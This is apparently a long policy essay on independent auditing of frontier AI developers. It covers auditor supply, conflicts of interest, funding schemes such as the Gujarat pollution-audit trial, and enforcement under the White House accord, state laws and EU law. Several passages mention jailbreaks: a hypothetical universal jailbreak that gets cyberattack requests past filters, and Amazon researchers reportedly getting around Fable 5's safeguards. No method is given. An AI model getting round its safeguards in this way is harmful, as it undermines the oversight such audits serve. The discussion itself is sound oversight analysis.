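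Whether a pool of a few hundred people is enough depends on the job. METR recently had six people working inside Anthropic. Placing six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, which may be more than METR's whole staff in January but is a small share of the pool. Full audits of security, safeguards and biology at every developer would need many more people, and not everyone in the pool has the right skills.

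There may also be too few leading developers to support a private market for audits. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their second assurance level would cost $1 million or more. If all six companies bought two a year at $2 million each, the market would be worth $24 million, much less than AISI's annual budget.

Competition would also make auditors less independent. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees counts as a possible threat to its independence. If one auditor had six equal clients, each would provide about 17 percent of its fees, which is already above both limits. If three auditors split those clients evenly, each client would provide half of its auditor's fees.

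Brundage and colleagues suggest getting around this with a higher limit for AI. Auditors could also specialise, so that one firm tested biology at all six companies and another examined security. This would spread each firm's income more evenly. A developer unhappy with the biology auditor would have nowhere else to go, but that may be an advantage for safety. The market could also grow to include smaller developers and companies that build products on frontier models. California's law may help create that larger market because it covers AI systems in general.

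Six developers therefore seem to justify several private auditors but not much of a competitive market. More than one is necessary because any auditor can make mistakes, and Leicht thinks it would be unreasonable to ask the government to rely on a single organisation. But auditors can check each other's work without competing for clients.

### Who audits the auditors

Accreditation is the most basic check on testers. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work on an audit, so newcomers could gain experience.

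A certificate shows that someone was competent when they earned it, but not that they did a particular audit well. To check the audits themselves, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and inspect finished audits. It could fine auditors or take away their accreditation, and would refer serious cases for enforcement. As a non-profit, it could pay staff more than a government agency could.

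A board could inspect an audit by having a second team repeat it with the same access. If both teams reach the same conclusion, that is some evidence that the first did its job, although they could share a blind spot. The PCAOB can inspect only a sample of audits, but because the frontier AI market is small, a board for it might face a dozen a year and could review them all. However, its inspectors would probably come from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors, so the board would compete with the auditors for staff.

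Companies or auditors might also try to take over the board, so Brundage and colleagues want many of its members to come from outside both groups. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members to limit any one country's influence. That would make the board more legitimate abroad but could slow its decisions.

California has started with a simpler measure, a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the law, which was signed on the same day as SB 813 and creates the register by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Anyone will be able to report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

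Until such bodies exist, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of audit quality, with public reports at least every quarter. A bad review could damage an auditor's reputation but couldn't stop the auditor from doing more audits. The six companies promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so their first audits may well have no stronger supervision than this.

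### Experts with ties to the companies

Many of the people best qualified to audit frontier developers have worked for one or own shares in one. Suppose a security expert left a developer last year and still holds $2 million of its shares. A critical report that lowered the share price by 5 percent would cost that expert $100,000. But excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few qualified auditors.

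Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. This is a reasonable compromise, though a team member with shares could still influence the findings in the part of the audit they know best. Former employees of a private company may also struggle to sell their shares quickly, and anyone with an ordinary index fund may own a little of several AI developers.

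The prospect of a job can influence an auditor as much as owning shares in the company can. An early draft of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law only prohibits auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply for one as soon as they finish. The law also prohibits audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but that standard is much more open to dispute than a fixed period.

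Brundage and colleagues support waiting periods for people moving between AI developers and auditors, in either direction. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, they would let a developer's recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. A lead auditor could then be in charge in name only while the subcontractor did the real work. To discourage this, they suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better results in financial auditing.

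None of these rules addresses the possibility that the rapport Leicht values could also make testers reluctant to embarrass company staff they have befriended. Leicht thinks the danger of testers being too lenient is greatest now, while companies can choose whether to let them in, and that testers could be tougher if the government required access. That would remove one source of pressure, but testers would still have friends and possible future employers at the company. Rotating testers among developers would help more, but new arrivals take time to learn how a company works, and there are few experienced teams to rotate.

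Testers can depend on developers for their tools as well. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A rival developer's model would have been a useful check on the findings, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

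Opponents of regulation cite the shortage of auditors as a reason not to require audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups exaggerated that shortage by calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". Demand for audits should attract more auditors, but suddenly requiring audits of every AI company would encourage rushed, low-quality work. Brundage and colleagues want regular public estimates of how many audits the field can handle, so that governments can raise their requirements as it grows. Starting with audits of the six largest developers would be manageable.

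## Who pays the testers

Audits of frontier developers would cost very little compared with what the developers earn. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They give these figures "with very high uncertainty". Automation could make audits cheaper, but auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings.

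The budget of AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, allows a rough check on the second figure. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to operate for two years with 14 staff, or about $460,000 per person per year. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and METR had six people inside the company. If all six worked on it full-time, the assessment would have cost about $590,000 at AVERI's rate, excluding computing costs. METR examined only one question, so $1 million looks low for an audit that also covers security, safeguards and release decisions.

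### A levy on revenue

The $24 million a year estimated earlier for the six companies that signed the White House accord would also pay for four second-level audits per company, at $1 million each. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so all the audits would cost about 0.07 percent of that. If the companies split the bill equally, each would pay $4 million, which is about what Anthropic received in revenue every half hour in the third quarter. Even if the audits cost five times as much, the companies could easily afford them.

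A levy on revenue would be more dependable than one on profit, since Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. But according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), the company's revenue rose from $4.59 billion in all of 2025 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A levy rate that raised $4 million in 2025 would have raised $29 million in those nine months. Whoever set the rate would have to revise it often, or the fund would soon have more money than the few available auditors could spend well.

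Hiring auditors is harder than paying for the audits. METR's founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier companies, so it has to compete with those companies for staff. Anthropic's revenue per employee was more than $6.6 million over the 12 months to September, so it can outbid a non-profit for almost anyone.

### How the fee can bias the result

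The six companies have promised to hire their own auditors, an arrangement known as auditee pays. It can bias results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Heron's developer can choose among three auditors who interpret ambiguous evidence differently. Given the same evidence, the strictest would object to half of all releases, the second to 30 percent and the most lenient to 10 percent. If developers know this and always hire the most lenient, the public will see objections to only 10 percent of releases. The other two auditors will lose work until they soften their standards or close.

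Once hired, the auditor hopes to be hired again. If it makes a profit of $200,000 a year from the developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, it has $1 million of future profit at stake. If a harsh report makes the auditor 30 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, the report costs it $300,000 on average, more than a year's profit from the audit. Even if the auditor never consciously makes this calculation, it may find the developer's explanations a little more convincing than it should.

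Testers also depend on developers for access, whether or not developers pay them. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily, so a tester who publishes something damaging may not get to examine the next model. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design of its 2026 pilot with four companies. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity.

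A fixed fee paid in advance solves only part of the problem. The developer can't withhold the money after reading a critical draft, but it still chooses the auditor, decides whether to rehire them and controls access to the next model, so the auditor in the example still stands to lose $300,000.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The large agencies earn most of their fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high ratings to many complex mortgage investments that later failed.

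*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies suggesting that fees from issuers affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans or bonds sold to investors in slices. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

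The second study doesn't prove which agency was right, but a simple difference in methods wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew with the money at stake. The first study is more useful for AI because it suggests a way to inspect auditors. An inspector could compare the technical staff's private conclusions with the published report and ask who made any changes and why.

A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required companies to pay upfront for ratings. This was essentially the fixed-fee solution, but companies could still choose which agency to pay. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every auditing market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

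### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit yearly audits from private firms that they chose and paid. The system had safeguards. The state certified the auditors, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

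Even so, factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. This suggests that auditors often didn't take all the required measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two heavily industrialised regions that were subject to these private audits. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, which made four changes:

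- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

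Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran backchecks at factories under the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors reported 7 percent of these factories as over the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the backchecks found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were suspiciously close to the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

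The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement wasn't just a result of better firms joining the trial.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the factories' past violations.

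Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so other factories had less to fear from an honest report.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

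### What carries over to AI

The trial is strong evidence that the same auditors will report more honestly when their incentives change. It also suggests that certification and rotation aren't enough, since Gujarat already had both.

But the experiment tested four changes together, so it doesn't show how much central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the changes to depend on each other. Without backchecks, for example, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. They have some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since auditors under the new system reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonus began, but they didn't assign the bonus at random. An AI fund that paid auditors centrally but never checked their work would leave out a part that may have been essential.

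Repeating a fifth of the 24 yearly audits in the earlier budget would add about five audits and roughly $5 million a year. The greater difficulty is deciding what counts as accurate. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of equipment. A second team of AI auditors can rerun Heron's network exercises, but nobody can measure the probability that Heron will contribute to a catastrophe. If auditors earned bonuses for matching a second team's answers, they might also favor questions with clear answers over the difficult judgments that matter most.

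The type of dishonesty probably differs too. Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have made up readings. Established AI testers have reputations to protect and are more likely to soften the wording of a report or agree to a narrow scope, which rerunning the tests wouldn't reveal. A reform of AI testing might therefore have less bias to remove, and the bias that remained might be harder to detect.

Random assignment would also be harder, because only one or two teams may be capable of answering some questions about frontier models, whereas between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the trial each year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to get to know a client. A fund could assign each developer an auditor for, say, three years and choose a different team for the backchecks.

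Factories in Gujarat risked closure if they didn't submit an audit, although about 30 percent failed to submit one in a typical year. Most frontier developers face no such penalty, so a developer could refuse access to an assigned auditor it disliked.

### How METR, AVERI and others are funded

Many of the best-known private testers rely mainly on donations. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

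AVERI's rules are slightly looser. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier companies among AVERI's donors, and says that no donor provides a majority of its funding. According to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), AVERI accepts model credits from frontier developers but no cash. It had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by January 2026.

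METR's ban on donations from AI company employees is a sensible precaution, because METR publishes verdicts on those companies and their employees often own shares in them. AVERI needs such a ban less because it mainly works on standards and policy. But Brundage also mentions plans for a few pilot audits, and a stricter rule would make those audits more credible.

Large donations can support a lot of testing. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tests models' safeguards, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had raised more than $30 million from several funders. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, lists in *Our Funding* a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that also supports AVERI. That grant is almost as large as the yearly budget for auditing all six companies.

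A testing group can depend heavily on one donor. If a major funder lost interest in AI or disagreed with the group's conclusions, the group might have to lay off much of its staff. Having several independent funders makes this less likely, but they may share views about which dangers matter. That could influence which tests get done, even if no donor ever comments on a result.

Model credits are a less obvious form of dependence. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Free use for testing is part of the access a tester needs, but free use for everyday research and programming is closer to a subsidy, because the tester would otherwise have to pay for it. Credits can't be paid out as salary, so they are probably less corrupting than cash, but a developer could still disrupt a tester's work by withdrawing them.

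AVERI has had offers of credits from five companies, so it depends less on any one of them for general work. But only Heron's developer can provide access to an unreleased version of Heron. If a rule requires that access, testers don't have to treat it as a favour. Kahn notes that the EU's code of practice calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access.

### Taxes, insurers, customers and a common fund

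Whoever pays the testers gains influence over them. At their third assurance level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay, but they don't recommend a particular funding model because there is so little evidence comparing the options.

| Source of money | Who gains influence | What could dry it up |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Politicians who set the budget | Spending cuts, or a government eager for AI investment |
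| Industry levy with assigned auditors | Whoever runs the fund | Companies that leave, if it is voluntary |
| Insurers | The few insurers willing to cover AI | Policies that exclude AI risks |
| Large customers | The biggest buyers | Customers who wait for others to pay |
| Philanthropy | A few large donors | A change in donors' priorities or wealth |
| Model credits without cash | The developer that provides them | A dispute with that developer |

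Taxes already fund government institutes and could also fund private auditors. This funding makes testers independent of developers' money, but the public would cover the cost of checking very rich companies, and legislators could cut the funding in any year's budget.

Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage told Kahn that insurers were moving quickly. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI and writes standards that auditors could check. Brundage and colleagues' paper takes a favourable view of insurers, but that view isn't entirely disinterested, since two of its many co-authors list the same company as their affiliation.

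An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond its coverage limit. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $500 million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that does $100 billion in damage. An audit that halved this risk would save the insurer an average of $250,000 a year, so it wouldn't pay $1 million for the audit, even though the audit would prevent an average of $50 million a year in total damage. Insurers are therefore better suited to funding audits of frequent, moderate harms than of rare catastrophes.

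In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) also doubt that insurance can work without strong liability laws, partly because AI risks could affect the whole world at once. Even with such laws, a developer can't pay for damage beyond its means. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. Some have asked regulators for permission to exclude it, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly.

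Large customers could afford to pay. Anthropic had around 250 customers that each paid it at least $10 million over 12 months. If they split the $4 million cost of Anthropic's audits equally, each would pay about $16,000. But every customer would benefit from an audit that the others paid for, so each has a reason not to contribute. Customers also care most about whether a product works and keeps their data safe, so they have less reason to pay for tests of whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

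Customers may be more useful for creating demand for audits, by refusing to buy from developers that haven't had one. Investors could create demand too. Kahn suggests that shareholders might sue a listed company that skipped audits if a failure of its AI later made its share price plunge. In both cases, though, the developer would probably still choose and pay the auditor.

Koivula and Tlaie's own plan comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. They took the idea from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which check products such as cars. In 1865, a steam boiler explosion at a German brewery killed one person. In response, more than 20 businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first TÜV.

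Under the plan, frontier developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie also want rotation of assessors, a protected way for them to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

Under one proposal, each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer. Six such companies would provide $60 million to $300 million, at least two and a half times the cost of the 24 audits. Capital spending would need a careful definition, because a developer that rents its computers might otherwise pay very little. Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

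The plan would stop developers from choosing their own auditors and make it much harder for one developer to threaten an auditor's income. It doesn't include Gujarat's backchecks, but the fund could easily afford them. The plan's main weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being assessed, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding. As with Hassabis's proposed standards body, the companies could withdraw their money or push for easier tests.

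The TÜV's founders had less reason to do this, because they worked near their own boilers and their association also insured them. Under the plan, AI developers would share the cost of inspections but not of each other's accidents, and much of the harm from an accident could fall on the public. A compulsory levy with an administrator that the companies can't replace would therefore be safer than a voluntary fund. The levy would need a law, which could also require developers to admit the auditors that the fund assigns.

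## Giving test results force

Independent, well-funded testers still need someone to act on their findings. Suppose Heron's testers discover on February 20, nine days before the planned release, that one phrasing gets almost any request for help with a cyberattack past the filters. They tell the developer the same day. Whether the developer then delays Heron depends on the consequences it could face for ignoring the finding.

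### Six consequences of a bad result

If the testers can only give private advice, the developer decides whether to fix the jailbreak, delay or launch anyway. This arrangement only requires a developer willing to listen. OpenAI acted on half of its reviewers' recommendations for gpt-oss, but developers are least likely to follow advice when doing so is expensive.

If the testers can publish, the developer also has to think about its reputation. The testers need a contract that stops the developer from suppressing the report, and readers who can understand it. If they found a jailbreak, they would have to keep its wording secret until the developer fixed it, so readers would have to trust the testers' account of how serious it was.

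Customers might then refuse to buy Heron, or insurers might refuse to cover it. In the earlier payoff example, losing customers was enough to make both developers wait. But customers need to see the result before they commit, and they need an alternative. If every leading model has a similar weakness, a bank will probably buy one of them anyway.

Legal liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes, or pay a fine for breaking a legal duty. The testers' report would be powerful evidence in court, because it would show that the developer knew about the jailbreak when it launched the model. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* similarly expects audits to help courts tell recklessness from a genuine accident. But a developer that fears such evidence has a reason to avoid tests, so liability works better alongside a duty to be tested. It also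 needs clear rules on who must pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, argue that insurance can complement such rules but can't replace them.

A fine deters a developer only if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Anthropic took in about $190 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 1 percent, each day of delay would cost $1.9 million in revenue. A $1 million fine, even if the company were sure to have to pay it, would not make it worth waiting one day, unless bad publicity cost the company more than the fine did.

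Under a duty to fix, the developer must repair the problem by a deadline and let the testers check the repair. Defining a repair is the hard part. Requiring the developer to block only the jailbreak's exact wording would be too weak, because an attacker can rephrase it, and a filter that nobody can ever get past is probably impossible. A workable standard might be that the testers fail to find another universal jailbreak in 200 hours of trying.

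The strongest consequence of a failed test is a block on release. Someone needs legal authority to impose it, and the testers have to finish before the launch. The block also needs a published threshold, a right of appeal and a time limit on the review, because without a time limit a slow review has the same effect as a refusal.

These consequences are ranked from weak to strong by how much choice they take away from the developer. A weaker one can still hurt more, since losing a few large customers could easily cost more than a fine.

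### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is the broadest current promise to use outside auditors. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text, which sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
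- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties and that no federal agency supervises it. The accord also doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors or require companies to publish the results. In practice, the auditors will give private advice to directors who have promised to act on it, with nobody outside the company to enforce that promise.

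The auditors' task is also narrow. They assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak filter works as designed.

Stan reports that the companies agreed in December that each should have an internal team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check.

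The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promises. This would give the accord some force. But it would be much easier to prove that a company hired no auditor than that it hired a lenient one, and the commission might never see the auditor's report. The institute also likes that companies can choose auditors without a government licence, but this lets them choose the most lenient.

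Some large companies made no promise. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the meeting but didn't sign.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

The US government had already blocked a model when the companies signed the accord. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order doesn't specify what should happen if the government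 finds a problem, and it expressly rules out using its section on the review to create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

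Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

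The government had also helped test the model before the launch. US officials, the UK's AISI, private groups and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned that narrower ones were probably unavoidable. Every frontier model would fail if any narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw it. If the jailbreak has to be serious, the government needed to say what made this one serious, but it gave no details in its letter to Anthropic.

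The government relaxed the order for some users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted it on June 30. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested a new safety filter. The outcome was close to a duty to fix, but the two sides negotiated its terms in private.

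The threat also affected OpenAI's next launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request to restrict GPT-5.6 as the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its release. This time the government didn't need a formal order. OpenAI agreed to the request, and about two weeks later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a wide launch.

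The June order is near the bottom of the scale on paper, with private access and no stated consequence, but in practice it operates alongside a power to block. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

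### State and European law

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, each time they launch a new frontier model, report how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require audits. An earlier draft would have required them annually, but only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly.

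SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Heron's developer had promised not to launch with a known universal jailbreak, launching would break the law. Without such a promise, launching would be legal under SB 53, but the developer couldn't tell the public that the filters were holding. The developer could also weaken its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

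New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, but sources disagree about whether it also requires an audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, citing the Associated Press, reported that New York requires a single audit once a developer is large enough to fall under the law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Neither source describes a yearly audit in New York. The law firm's comparison is probably more reliable than a second-hand news report.

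The Illinois governor signed the state's bill on July 6. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them.

Illinois's audits check whether a developer followed its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so the auditor doesn't have to decide what is safe enough. That weakens the objection from TechNet, a technology trade group, that Illinois was asking private companies to make highly subjective safety judgments without national standards. But it also means that a developer with a weak framework can pass.

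The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further on testing by requiring developers that sign it to appoint qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, in addition to doing their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip outside tests for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable reference model. It can also skip them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

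Both exceptions have sensible purposes. Retesting a slightly altered model from scratch wastes scarce experts' time, and a rule nobody can follow would stop launches for no good reason. But the developer is the first to judge whether each exception applies, and it could make the second easier to use by offering evaluators poor terms.

Signing the code is optional, but the AI Act it is based on is binding. The European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million.

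| Arrangement | Outside testing | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Promised, with auditors the company chooses | A report to the board and a promise to fix the problem |
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary access for the government | Nothing stated |
| US export controls | None required | An immediate block, as with Fable 5 |
| California's SB 53 | None required, but developers must disclose any | A fine if the developer broke its own framework or misled the public |
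| Illinois' law | Annual audits from 2028 | A fine for violating the law |
| EU law and code | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | A large fine, restriction or withdrawal |

US states can impose modest fines, and the federal government can shut a model down overnight, but no US rule in the table requires a developer to fix a serious problem by a set date and let an outsider check the fix.

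### The proposals for federal law

Most of the 2026 proposals would require some outside testing, but they disagree mainly about who could stop a release. Anthropic called for compulsory third-party tests alongside its June framework. Even in its statement protesting the shutdown, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

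The Next Web reported in October that, under the bill Anthropic later circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, though Anthropic had suggested in June that the government explore licensing them. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill Anthropic circulated would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

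"Imminent" is a demanding standard for this kind of risk. A model with a 1 in 50 chance of causing a catastrophe each year is far too dangerous to release, but a government lawyer would struggle to prove that the catastrophe was about to happen. The requirement would prevent the government from blocking many releases arbitrarily, but it would probably also prevent many justified blocks.

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint drew criticism that its evaluator could not block a release. The company has also supported the state laws, which rely on disclosure and fines, as the basis for a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism".

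Two proposals from members of Congress would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to run compulsory evaluations of advanced AI systems, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Representative Lori Trahan wants the government to accredit private organisations to work inside the companies and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short, according to a statement in Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

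Trahan's version has the advantage that testers would report what they found and a public authority would decide what to do about it. Testers with their own veto would face much more pressure from developers, and they would hold that power without having been elected.

The case for giving a public authority a veto rests on harms that money can't repair. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and a developer that would go bankrupt either way has no more financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one. Publication and liability can be much more effective for smaller harms.

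### Capture and the cost to small developers

There is some reason to worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the bodies meant to oversee it. The accord leaves the six signatories to develop safety standards together. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and confidential information responded to concerns from Anthropic and others.

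A company's support for a law doesn't prove capture, since a careful developer benefits when its rivals face the same tests. Under self-governance the company already has full control, so a captured tester with no veto leaves the public little worse off, as long as nobody thinks the tester is independent. A captured authority with a veto could do more damage than self-governance, because the leading companies could use the veto to keep competitors out of the market.

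Burdensome tests could also unintentionally keep competitors out. The $500 million revenue threshold largely addresses this. A $1 million audit would cost a company just above the threshold 0.2 percent of its revenue, and a university or start-up would pay nothing. Desai argues that requirements should match the risk, because smaller companies would otherwise be unable to take part and their products would go unchecked.

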